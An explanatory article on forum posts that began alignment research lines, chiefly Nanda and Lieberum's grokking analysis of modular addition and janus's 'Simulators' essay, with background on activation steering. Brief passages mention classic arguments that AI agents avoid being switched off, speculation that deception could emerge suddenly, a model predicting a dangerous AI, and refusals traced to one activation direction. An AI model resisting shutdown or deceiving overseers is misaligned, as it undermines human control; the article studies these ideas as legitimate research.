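# Forum posts that began major lines of AI alignment research

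## Forum posts, papers and the technical ideas the cases need

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Its researchers write papers, as other computer scientists do, but many of them also write posts on two linked websites. LessWrong is a public discussion site where anyone can post and readers vote and comment. The AI Alignment Forum is a site for alignment research, run by the same team. Only members can post there directly, and whatever they post appears on LessWrong as well. Several well-known lines of alignment research started as posts on these sites and only later produced papers. Five of them are the subject here:

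- Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which they posted on 15 August, worked out the procedure that a small neural network had learned for modular addition, the kind of addition that wraps round like hours on a clock.
- In September 2022 a writer under the name janus argued in "Simulators" that a language model resembles a simulator, and that the characters in its text are things it simulates.
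- In February 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described glitch tokens, odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that language models could not repeat and that set off strange replies.
- In May 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues changed what the language model GPT-2-XL wrote by adding numbers to its internal state while it ran.
- In April 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues traced the refusals of chat models to a single direction in that internal state.

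What did posting these results on a forum add to their speed and uptake that a paper alone would not have? Speed means the post's head start, measured as the time between the post and the first paper on the same result. Uptake means how others used the result, whether in follow-up studies, tools, laboratory practice or vocabulary.

### Publishing on the forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site about reasoning well. The Alignment Forum's developers began testing it in July 2018 and launched it that October as the successor to a smaller site, the Agent Foundations Forum. In the site's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, they explained why they preferred a forum to a journal. Alignment was a young field without agreed methods, and they thought immediate publication, easy linking and ratings by many readers would help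 the field find such methods.

Established users can publish posts on LessWrong without an editor or referee reading them first. A staff member checks each new user's first post or comment before it goes live. The staff list what they reject, usually with an explanation, on a public page that they introduced in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. Common grounds for rejection include muddled reasoning and ignorance of earlier discussion on the site. In 2026, after all five posts had been published, the staff added a filter that also applies to established users. Under the rules in *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*, software rejects posts that score too high on a test for AI-written text, and authors must put any such text in labelled blocks.

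The Alignment Forum is much harder to enter. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. An administrator, replying to a complaint in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, explained that the staff accept almost no applications and prefer to invite people. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *This is how submissions work for non-members*, a non-member's post goes up on LessWrong while the forum takes up to three days to decide whether to accept it. Membership therefore affects where a post appears and who can answer it there, but the public can read the post either way.

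Readers can vote a post's score, or karma, up or down, and votes from users with high karma count for more. Posts that are both recent and highly scored appear more prominently on the front page. Moderators also curate about three posts a week, marking them with a star and emailing them to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 by January 2025. The moderators curated the post by Nanda and Lieberum.

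Comments appear under the post, and both authors and commenters can edit what they wrote. Under the grokking post, a user named dsj argued that the sudden change Nanda and Lieberum had studied was a by-product of one popular training algorithm. In January 2023, dsj withdrew the argument in a note above it and explained the mistaken assumption, so readers now see the claim and its retraction together.

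Since 2019, the staff of LessWrong have run an annual review of posts about a year after they appear. They liken it to peer review and say its purpose is to check whether posts still seem valuable after the first excitement has gone. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the round that opened in December 2025, sets out the procedure for posts from 2024. Posts with at least two positive votes in a preliminary ballot went on to a month of written reviews, and those with at least one review went on to the final ballot. A vote of strength 1 used 1 point, strength 4 used 10 and strength 9 used 45, so a voter with the full 500 points could cast at most eleven votes of strength 9. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that users nominated 671 of 4,826 posts, and that 196 got a review and a positive total. The site chose 50 for its "Best of LessWrong" list, about 1% of the posts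 written that year. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

A place on that list is decent evidence that regular users of the site still found a post useful, and weaker evidence that its claims are true. A commenter under the announcement objected that the review looks for posts worth praising and doesn't try to show that popular ones are false. Another pointed out that a critical review of a post with no reviews yet sends it through to the final ballot, so a critic may do better to keep quiet. Both objections seem right. "Simulators", an essay without experiments, ranked third among 339 nominated posts after the first vote in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*.

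### Preprints and conferences

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before or without peer review. Machine learning researchers usually post preprints on arXiv, a free repository started in 1991. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is a suitable kind of document but do not referee it, and a paper can appear within days. Authors can post a corrected version, and the old one stays available. Readers cannot vote on papers or post comments on the site.

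Once written, a preprint does not take much longer to appear than a post. Most of the extra time goes into writing it. A paper needs a survey of earlier work, a conventional layout and experiments that will convince sceptical strangers, whereas a post can go up without much of this and ask for comments. Forum users have long argued over whether authors should do the extra work.

Getting onto arXiv has also become harder since the five posts appeared. Until January 2026, a first-time submitter needed only an email address from a reputable institution, Library Learning Space (2026) reported. Now an established arXiv author in the same field must endorse them. In computer science, arXiv takes position papers and review articles only after a journal or conference has accepted them, The Decoder reported. The cause is a surge in submissions, many of them written with AI. *Fair Moderation, Equitable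 Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and announces a limit on how often any one person can submit, which starts at two papers a month (telescoper, 2026). If moderators classed an essay like "Simulators" as a position paper, an unaffiliated author would find it much harder to get it onto arXiv today than in 2022.

Peer review adds more time, and in machine learning it happens mainly at conferences. The 2026 calendar of NeurIPS, one of the largest, is typical. Authors had to submit full papers by 6 May. They received the referees' reports on 22 July, had a week from 27 July to discuss them, and learned the decision on 24 September, twenty weeks after the deadline. The conference is in December. Authors whose result is ready in June must wait for another conference or for the next year.

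Authors can put a preprint on arXiv the day they submit to a conference, and many do, so readers can often see a paper months before the referees decide on it. A forum post's head start is therefore the time between the post and the first paper in any form, including preprints. Measuring to the conference instead would make posting look far more valuable than it was.

### Two ways a post begins a line of research

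Authors sometimes turn their posts into papers. They add experiments, answer the comments and submit the paper, which later researchers cite. In other cases, other people build on the post itself by repeating its experiment, extending it or borrowing its terms, whether or not its authors ever write anything more formal.

How much credit a forum post deserves depends on whether a paper was already planned. If so, the result would have been published anyway, and posting can only have made it public earlier and brought some criticism and extra readers. When outsiders picked up a post that had no paper behind it, the research that followed might not have happened without the post.

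In real cases, an idea can spread through both a forum post and a paper. In a review of his own post for the 2022 round, Nanda discussed the paper that he and others had based on it, which a leading conference accepted in 2023, and listed papers by other groups that built on the results. Those groups could have learned of the work from either version. We can't tell which from the paper's citation count, so the later history of each case has to rest on dates, acknowledgements and what the people involved have said about where they found the idea.

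### Tokens, activations and directions

All five posts are about transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and after that the weights stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input, so they change with every input. Most of the five posts belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out the algorithms a trained network has learned.

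A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, from a fixed list. GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens. For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network. A list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. GPT-2-XL's embeddings have 1,600 dimensions.

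Each layer of a transformer reads the vector at every token position, computes something from it and adds the result back. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part works on each position separately. Suppose a tiny model has two layers and uses vectors of three numbers. Its input is "Everyone clapped. The film was", and the embedding of the last token, "was", is (1, 0, 1). If the first layer adds (0, 1, 1), the vector becomes (1, 1, 2). If the second layer brings in information about the applause from "clapped" and adds (2, 0, 0), the vector becomes (3, 1, 2). This running vector is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it rather than replace it, a researcher can add another vector at any point, and the later layers will process the sum like any other input.

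To choose the next token, the model gives every token a score. It multiplies the final vector, entry by entry, with that token's own vector and adds up the products. (Real models rescale the final vector first.) Suppose the vector for "wonderful" is (1, 1, 0) and the vector for "terrible" is (0, 0, 1). Their scores are then 3 + 1 = 4 and 2. Each token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score, so if these were the only two candidates, "wonderful" would have a probability of *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*²), or about 88%. The model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation to produce longer text.

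A direction in this space is the way an arrow points, regardless of its length. Researchers have found that some directions track a recognisable property of the text, and one way to look for them is to subtract one average from another. Suppose that the activations at this point in the toy model average (4, 3, 2) over many texts of praise and (1, −1, 2) over many complaints. The difference is (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives an arrow of length one, *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The direction for praise therefore combines two entries of the vector. Multiplying and summing as before measures how far the present vector points along it, which gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

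A researcher who has found a direction can use it to change the activations. Adding (3, 4, 0) to the residual stream pushes the model towards praise, and a vector used this way is called a steering vector. Subtracting 2.6 times *d* removes the stream's component along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Residual stream at "was" | Amount along *d* | Score of "wonderful" | Score of "terrible" | Chance of "wonderful" |
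|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| After adding (3, 4, 0): (6, 5, 2) | 7.6 | 11 | 2 | 99.99% |
| After removing *d*: (1.44, −1.08, 2) | 0 | 0.36 | 2 | 16% |

The weights are the same in all three rows. Activation engineering means changing a model's behaviour in this way, by altering its activations while it runs, without retraining. It can also test whether a direction influences what the model writes, which measurement alone cannot do. The figure of 2.6 shows only that the direction is correlated with praise, which could be true even if it had no effect on the output. The second and third rows show that the output depends on it. The test is harder to interpret in a real model, because dozens of layers may follow the change and an added vector can have unintended effects on other properties of the text.

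## How a small network learned modular addition: the grokking post of August 2022

Nanda and Lieberum started from a puzzle that researchers at OpenAI had reported seven months earlier. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of simple operations, showing them some entries and testing them on the rest. One network learned division modulo 97 from half the table. Within 1,000 training steps it had memorised nearly all the entries it was shown, yet for about 100,000 steps it did little better than chance on the others. Then its accuracy on unseen entries began to climb, and after almost a million steps it was close to perfect. The researchers called this late improvement grokking.

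The cause of the jump was unclear, since the network had already been answering its training examples correctly for a very long time. One proposal was that training wanders at random among solutions that fit the training examples until it happens on one that also works on new ones. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers formed a ring, but they did not follow up on this clue.

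Nanda, who had recently left the AI company Anthropic and was working independently, and Lieberum reduced the problem to a transformer with one layer. The network's task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 wraps round to 37 (150 − 113). There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The network trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, and was tested on the rest. It received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. Training used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so that only weights that keep improving the answers stay large. The network memorised its examples in the first thousand or so epochs (passes through the training set) and grokked at around 10,000.

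### The algorithm

Lieberum noticed that the activations of these networks rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles.

For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The embedding converts the input *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*. This step is easy because the embedding can store any values for each symbol. It also handles the wraparound, since adding 113 to a number moves the point exactly *k* times around the circle, back to where it started.

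Next, the network combines the two points with the school identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Multiplication is the hard part for a transformer, because the trigonometric identities require products and most of its operations are weighted sums. The network approximates these products using its attention and its 512 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero.

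Finally, it scores every candidate answer *c* with a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The output weights contain cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) as constants, so this step is another weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the *c* that equals *a* + *b* modulo 113 gets the highest score.

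The calculation can be done by hand for a twelve-hour clock, with 12 written as 0, where 8 + 7 should give 3. With *k* = 1, each hour is 30°. This puts 8 at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 7 at 210°, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 for the cosine of the sum, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 for its sine. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is the position of 3.

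But 2 and 4 score almost as well, at 0.87. Even if the network multiplied these scores by 10 before turning them into probabilities, 3 would still get only 65%. A second frequency fixes this. With *k* = 5, each hour is 150°, so 2 and 4 land far from 3.

| Candidate | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
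| 0 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 and 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

After the same multiplication by 10, the summed scores give 3 a probability of 99.99%.

With 113 numbers the problem is worse, because at any single frequency the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network that Nanda analyzed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores 0.99 and 0.96 at those two frequencies, but −0.65 at frequency 52.

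Nanda hadn't expected this method or designed the training to encourage it. To check it, Nanda and Lieberum fitted the formula, a weighted sum of five cosines, to the network's scores for all candidates on all inputs. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. They then replaced the network's scores with the formula's. The loss, which is lower when the right answer gets a higher probability, fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5% that the formula left out had been making the answers slightly worse.

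### What the paper added

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) came out five months after the post and tested the same algorithm much more thoroughly. Most of the new tests were ablations, in which a researcher deletes part of a network's computation and measures the damage. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The output weights use just ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability.

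They also checked that the first network was not a fluke. Four more networks, identical except for their random starting weights, learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. Networks with two layers, with other amounts of training data, and with the moduli 53 and 109 also learned the algorithm. These checks matter more than any single ablation, because the post had analysed one network closely and listed comparing random starts as future work.

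Knowing the final algorithm made it possible to look for it earlier in training. The paper defines two progress measures for this, which change smoothly while the visible performance jumps. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when its scores may use only the five key frequencies, so it measures how well the general solution works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, so it measures how well the network could do from memory. The post already included excluded loss and a measure similar to restricted loss, called "trig loss". The paper used its two measures to divide training into three phases.

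| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The middle row is surprising because test results barely changed for 8,000 epochs while the network moved steadily from memorising answers to calculating them with trigonometry. The memorised part was still adding wrong scores on sums the network had never seen, and test results improved suddenly only when weight decay removed that part. Such steady progress is hard to reconcile with a random walk, an explanation Nanda and Lieberum had already rejected in the post on the same grounds.

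The measures have a serious limitation, which Nanda and colleagues acknowledged. To compute them, a researcher must already know which frequencies the finished network uses, and even then they don't predict when the jump will come, so they would be of little use for warning that a network still in training is about to gain a new ability. That has not changed much. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, describes progress measures as something researchers typically derive from the finished mechanism and then apply to earlier stages, and names grokking as the setting where they have been demonstrated most completely.

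### Why the general solution wins

The progress measures track the switch but don't explain why training would build a second solution when the first already fits every example. In the post, Nanda and Lieberum argued that memorising takes more weight as the number of examples grows, whereas a general rule takes the same weight for any number of them. With enough data, the rule therefore needs less weight than memorising, and weight decay favours it. In their account, the network memorises first only because the parts of the general solution are of little use until all are in place. The paper moved this reasoning to an appendix as speculation.

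Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a testable theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), which cited that appendix and thanked both Nanda and Lieberum for discussions. They called a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. To measure memorisation alone, they trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule, and found that the weights needed for a given score grew with the number of examples. In networks that had learned the general rule, the weights needed did not depend on the number of examples.

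If this account is right, there is a critical amount of data at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and networks trained on close to that amount should behave unusually. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if its training continued on a small enough part of the data. This happened, and they named it "ungrokking". Accuracy on unseen sums fell sharply at a threshold that was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory required. They also looked for networks that would grok only partway, and at least six of 200 training runs near the critical size did, one of them with 83% accuracy on unseen sums. The ungrokking result is more convincing, since the theory allowed for partial grokking but didn't imply it.

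The theory can't fully explain grokking, because it depends on weight decay and grokking sometimes happens without it. The famous million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues suggested that ordinary training has a similar but weaker built-in pressure. That would fit the post's finding that cutting weight decay to a hundredth of its usual strength delayed grokking about sixtyfold but did not prevent it.

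*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) showed that grokking depends heavily on how large the weights are at the start of training. Changing their size produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. Researchers also soon found grokking in deep networks other than transformers, according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), although some had suspected that the transformer design was responsible.

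### Do all networks find the same algorithm?

Analyzing one network by hand is far more useful if other networks work the same way. Researchers use the term "universality" for this hoped-for similarity, and modular addition became a good place to test for it.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the work from modular addition to groups in general. The project began with a conversation at a party, and Chughtai carried it out under Nanda's supervision in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another element of the set, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects, which combine by doing one after the other. Mathematicians can represent the elements of any finite group as matrices, so that combining two elements means multiplying their matrices. The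 paper proposed that networks multiply these matrices, then score each candidate answer *c* by multiplying the product by the inverse of *c*'s matrix and summing the diagonal of the result. Nanda's algorithm for addition modulo 113 is a special case of this method, in which the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

They tested networks on seven groups and found evidence for what they called weak universality. Every network used some version of the method, but which matrices it learned, how many and in what order depended on its random starting weights. The shared method is itself open to dispute, because Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analyzed similar networks that had learned to combine reorderings and reported a different algorithm, built on smaller groups inside the large one.

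For addition itself, a small change in the design of the network was enough to change the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, worked modulo 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant and so could not multiply its inputs. The standard network used Nanda's method, which they called the Clock. The other used what they called the Pizza. It also puts the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between *a* and *b*, which lies inside the circle, and works out the answer from the direction of that point. Its score for a candidate is

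|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The added factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, which makes the method fail when two numbers are opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock, the halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the first pair should give 8 and the second 10. The network overcomes this by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one will not be opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle in turn, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for 75%. Some other networks ran several imperfect Pizzas at once, or used methods with no circle at all.

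*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) unifies the two methods at a more abstract level. In a Pizza network that adds modulo 59, neurons with frequency 15 respond to numbers about 4 apart, because 59/15 is 3.93. Neurons in a Clock network show a similar pattern. Each frequency narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. (This spacing also explains the near miss at frequency 14 above, since 113/14 is about 8.) This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives the conditions under which remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5.

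The networks therefore share a broad strategy but often differ in the circuit that carries it out. This is awkward for safety, because someone checking a particular model for a dangerous mechanism needs to know about the circuit in that model.

### Language models and Nanda's reservations

Nanda and Lieberum ended the post with a list of open problems, including whether language models also add this way. Two studies in 2025 gave partial answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles of several sizes with a straight line for magnitude. They argued that the models add by a version of the Clock. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One pathway estimated the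 size of the answer, while another used something like a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Neither study explained the whole computation, but the circles do seem to carry over to language models, along with estimates and lookups that the small network did not need.

Nanda thinks people make too much of the result. In his review of the post for LessWrong's 2022 round, he was proud of it as proof that researchers can recover a non-trivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. But he wrote that the techniques were specific to modular addition and not much use on real models, and that even a one-layer language model is far harder to interpret than admirers of this work tend to assume. He also saw little value in analyzing more toy networks of this kind, and had largely stopped doing so. When a commenter called the post some of the most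 significant alignment work in years, Nanda replied that he wouldn't rank it that highly.

He was equally cautious about grokking as a guide to how language models learn. He called it a fragile state that appears only when the settings are just right, and the experiments support this. Networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the sums generalised at once, while those trained on 10% or 20% had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. They couldn't produce grokking at all with a modulus of 401. Large language models train under very different conditions, since they rarely see the same text twice.

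Nanda and Lieberum also suggested in the post that each circuit in a network forms in its own sudden jump, and that large models seem to improve smoothly only because their overall performance averages over many such jumps. In a small network learning to add five-digit numbers, each digit of the answer did improve in a separate jump. If dangerous abilities such as deception arrived this way, weaker versions might not appear first to warn developers. Nanda called the idea speculation in the post, and in his later review he wrote that it still needed much more evidence from real models.

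The post also presented the result as a sign that neural networks in general can be reverse engineered. Enthusiasm for reverse engineering them completely has since faded, including among the people best placed to try. Nanda explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team had turned to work it could test on safety problems in today's models. Jack Lindsey's "Interpretability team priorities update" announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. His team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and shifted its focus to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these translations, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

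## Language models as simulators: the post of September 2022

"Simulators", which janus posted in September 2022, proposes a way of describing language models that janus had arrived at mainly by writing long texts with GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020. The post contains no experiment, whereas Nanda and Lieberum had made a claim the month before about one small network, which anyone with the network's weights could check. By janus's account, most of the ideas in "Simulators" were already about two years old, and janus probably wouldn't have written them up without repeated urging from other people.

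The essay is about what researchers now call base models, which have only learned to predict the next token of existing text. ChatGPT, which came out about three months later, differs from a base model in ways that greatly affect how well the argument has held up.

### Why the older categories did not fit

Writers on AI risk developed much of their theory before there were capable systems to study. They sorted possible AIs into a few kinds. An agent pursues a goal, an oracle answers questions truthfully, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does one specific job. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on a similar list. janus argued that a base model is none of these.

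Agents mattered most because the classic arguments about AI danger concern them. In those arguments, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A base model can write lines for a character who behaves this way, but it can just as easily write lines for that character's enemy, or end the scene and stop writing either character.

Some people replied that the model is still an agent, one whose goal is to predict text. janus thought this led to false expectations. An agent with that goal would try to make its text easier to predict, but training does not encourage a base model to do this. During training, the model receives an existing passage, not its own writing, and gives probabilities for the next token. The training process then adjusts the model's weights according to the probability it gave the actual next token. The model's output has no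 effect on which passage comes next.

Training rewards realistic text, whether or not it is true, so a base model isn't an oracle either. janus quoted a user who told GPT-3 to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself and immediately got the correct answer. A poor test score may therefore reflect only a poor prompt. Obeying commands like a genie and doing set tasks like a tool are just two of the many patterns a model can continue.

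### Simulators and simulacra

janus chose the word "simulator" and explained it by comparison with physics. The laws of physics are a fixed rule for how one state of the world leads to the next. They apply equally to rocks and to people with plans, and nobody concludes that the laws themselves have plans. When a student fails an exam, we don't say that the laws of physics got the answers wrong.

In this comparison, the trained model is the rule, the text so far is the state of the world, and each new token is one step forward in time. A simulacrum is anything the text portrays, such as a character with goals or something without goals, like the weather. A text can portray several simulacra at once.

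Training pushes a model towards this role through its loss. For each token, the loss is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose people in a certain situation say "yes" 70% of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. If it gives 90% instead, its average loss is 0.76. The model does best by matching the true frequencies, including how often people are wrong, whereas a system trying only to give the best answer would give the same one every time.

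janus drew from this what they called the prediction orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's original orthogonality thesis is that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If such agents are possible and a model can predict them, then a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to the limit set by the model's own power. A better predictor need not produce cleverer or more ambitious characters, since it also gets better at predicting foolish ones. janus added the important condition that training must really have produced a model that only predicts, but left open how to test that.

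### One prompt in these terms

Suppose a base model receives this prompt: "Is 91 a prime number?" the teacher asked. Tom put down his phone and said

The right answer is no, because 91 is 7 × 13. But the model's task is to predict Tom's answer, and the prompt doesn't show whether he is careful. If 60% of such stories have a careless Tom who would say "yes" 80% of the time, and the other 40% have a careful Tom who would say "yes" 10% of the time, an ideal predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52.

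If the random draw picks "yes", the word becomes part of the text, and the chance that Tom is careless rises to 0.48/0.52, or 92%. The next lines will probably portray a careless boy, although nothing had decided this when the story began. (A real model need not carry out this sum. The sum gives the probabilities that a perfect predictor would reach by whatever method.)

If a professor of number theory replaces Tom, "no" becomes almost certain. In janus's terms, it is a mistake to ask whether the model knows that 91 isn't prime, because the same weights produce both the professor, who knows it, and the first Tom, who doesn't. Goals work the same way. Tom may be desperate to get back to his phone, but if a fire alarm rings in the next line, his plan ends there, and a pure predictor would have no reason to protect that plan.

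### Who took up the idea

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, wrote an essay about the post in early 2023 and applied its idea to ChatGPT. OpenAI had further trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Alexander had assumed that this turned a simulator into something else. After reading a remark by another blogger, nostalgebraist, he decided that it had only limited the simulator to a single character, the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Most later versions of the idea concern this character. Alexander himself wasn't sure that alignment researchers could learn anything from the idea that they couldn't learn by thinking about agents directly.

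The idea reached the academic literature in May 2023, when *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) cited janus for the picture of a model as a simulator that can produce endlessly many simulacra. The post and the paper seem to share authors. According to a commenter on LessWrong, janus is two people called Kyle and Laria, and the paper's second and third authors are Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Murray Shanahan, of DeepMind and Imperial College London, was the new author. janus later described the paper as a restatement of "Simulators", and was surprised that *Nature* accepted it, since neither version made the kind of claim that academics usually consider substantial.

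Shanahan and colleagues left out most of the forum's jargon and added a useful example. In a game of twenty questions, a person has a chatbot think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, which shows that it had never settled on one. They argued that a chatbot's character is undecided in the same way, like Tom's, and that each line of the conversation rules out some possibilities. They noted that a chatbot could avoid this by first writing down an object in a hidden monologue. Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they reply, so the example is less general than it was in 2023.

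The paper gave other academics a conventional source to cite. *Nature* published it later in 2023, and Shanahan used the vocabulary again in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024). *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) credits the terms to Shanahan and colleagues when it explains how a prompt can favour some simulacra over others. A count of citations to the post would miss this indirect influence.

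*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, resembles "Simulators" but developed alongside it. It also treats language models as predictors, and examines how people could safely prompt very powerful ones. One of the main risks it discusses is that a model might predict text written by another, dangerous AI. Hubinger and his co-author Johannes Treutlein had both commented on a draft of "Simulators", and janus linked to earlier posts by each of them on related questions, so the influence probably ran in both directions.

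*the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), a long essay on the assistant character, is more closely linked to "Simulators". It mainly argues that developers began with a very thin description of this character, and that models filled in the rest, partly from what people write about language models. nostalgebraist had earlier reviewed "Simulators" for LessWrong. The post had seemed obvious to them on first reading, but they came to value having one name for a mistake they used to have to argue against case by case. In the comments under *the void*, they wrote in janus's terms that "the LLM is a simulator while the character is a simulacrum". They also urged developers to write the character deliberately and in full, since training will create some character whether or not anyone plans it.

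By 2026 Anthropic had adopted a version of the idea. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out a view they had found useful there for several years. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, the first stage of training. Later stages, called post-training, then select and refine one of them, the Assistant. They claimed no originality and cited "Simulators" along with five other works, among them the paper by Shanahan and colleagues, *Conditioning Predictive Models*, nostalgebraist's essay and an independent paper of 2022 by Jacob Andreas. The citation shows that people at Anthropic knew the post and thought it relevant, but with so many sources, it can't show that they would have thought differently without it.

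If the Assistant borrows from the AIs described in its training data, stories about murderous computers set a bad example for it. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the data, and they regard the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models partly as a description of a new kind of character. Hubinger, who agreed with almost everything in nostalgebraist's essay, had doubted that writing about future alignment problems has a substantial effect. A 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite, suggests that it can have some effect. Increasing the share of pre-training text about badly behaved AIs made the finished assistant behave worse, and increasing the share about well-behaved ones made it behave better. The experiment doesn't show how much effect the ordinary amount of such writing on the internet has.

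### Does predicting people mean simulating them?

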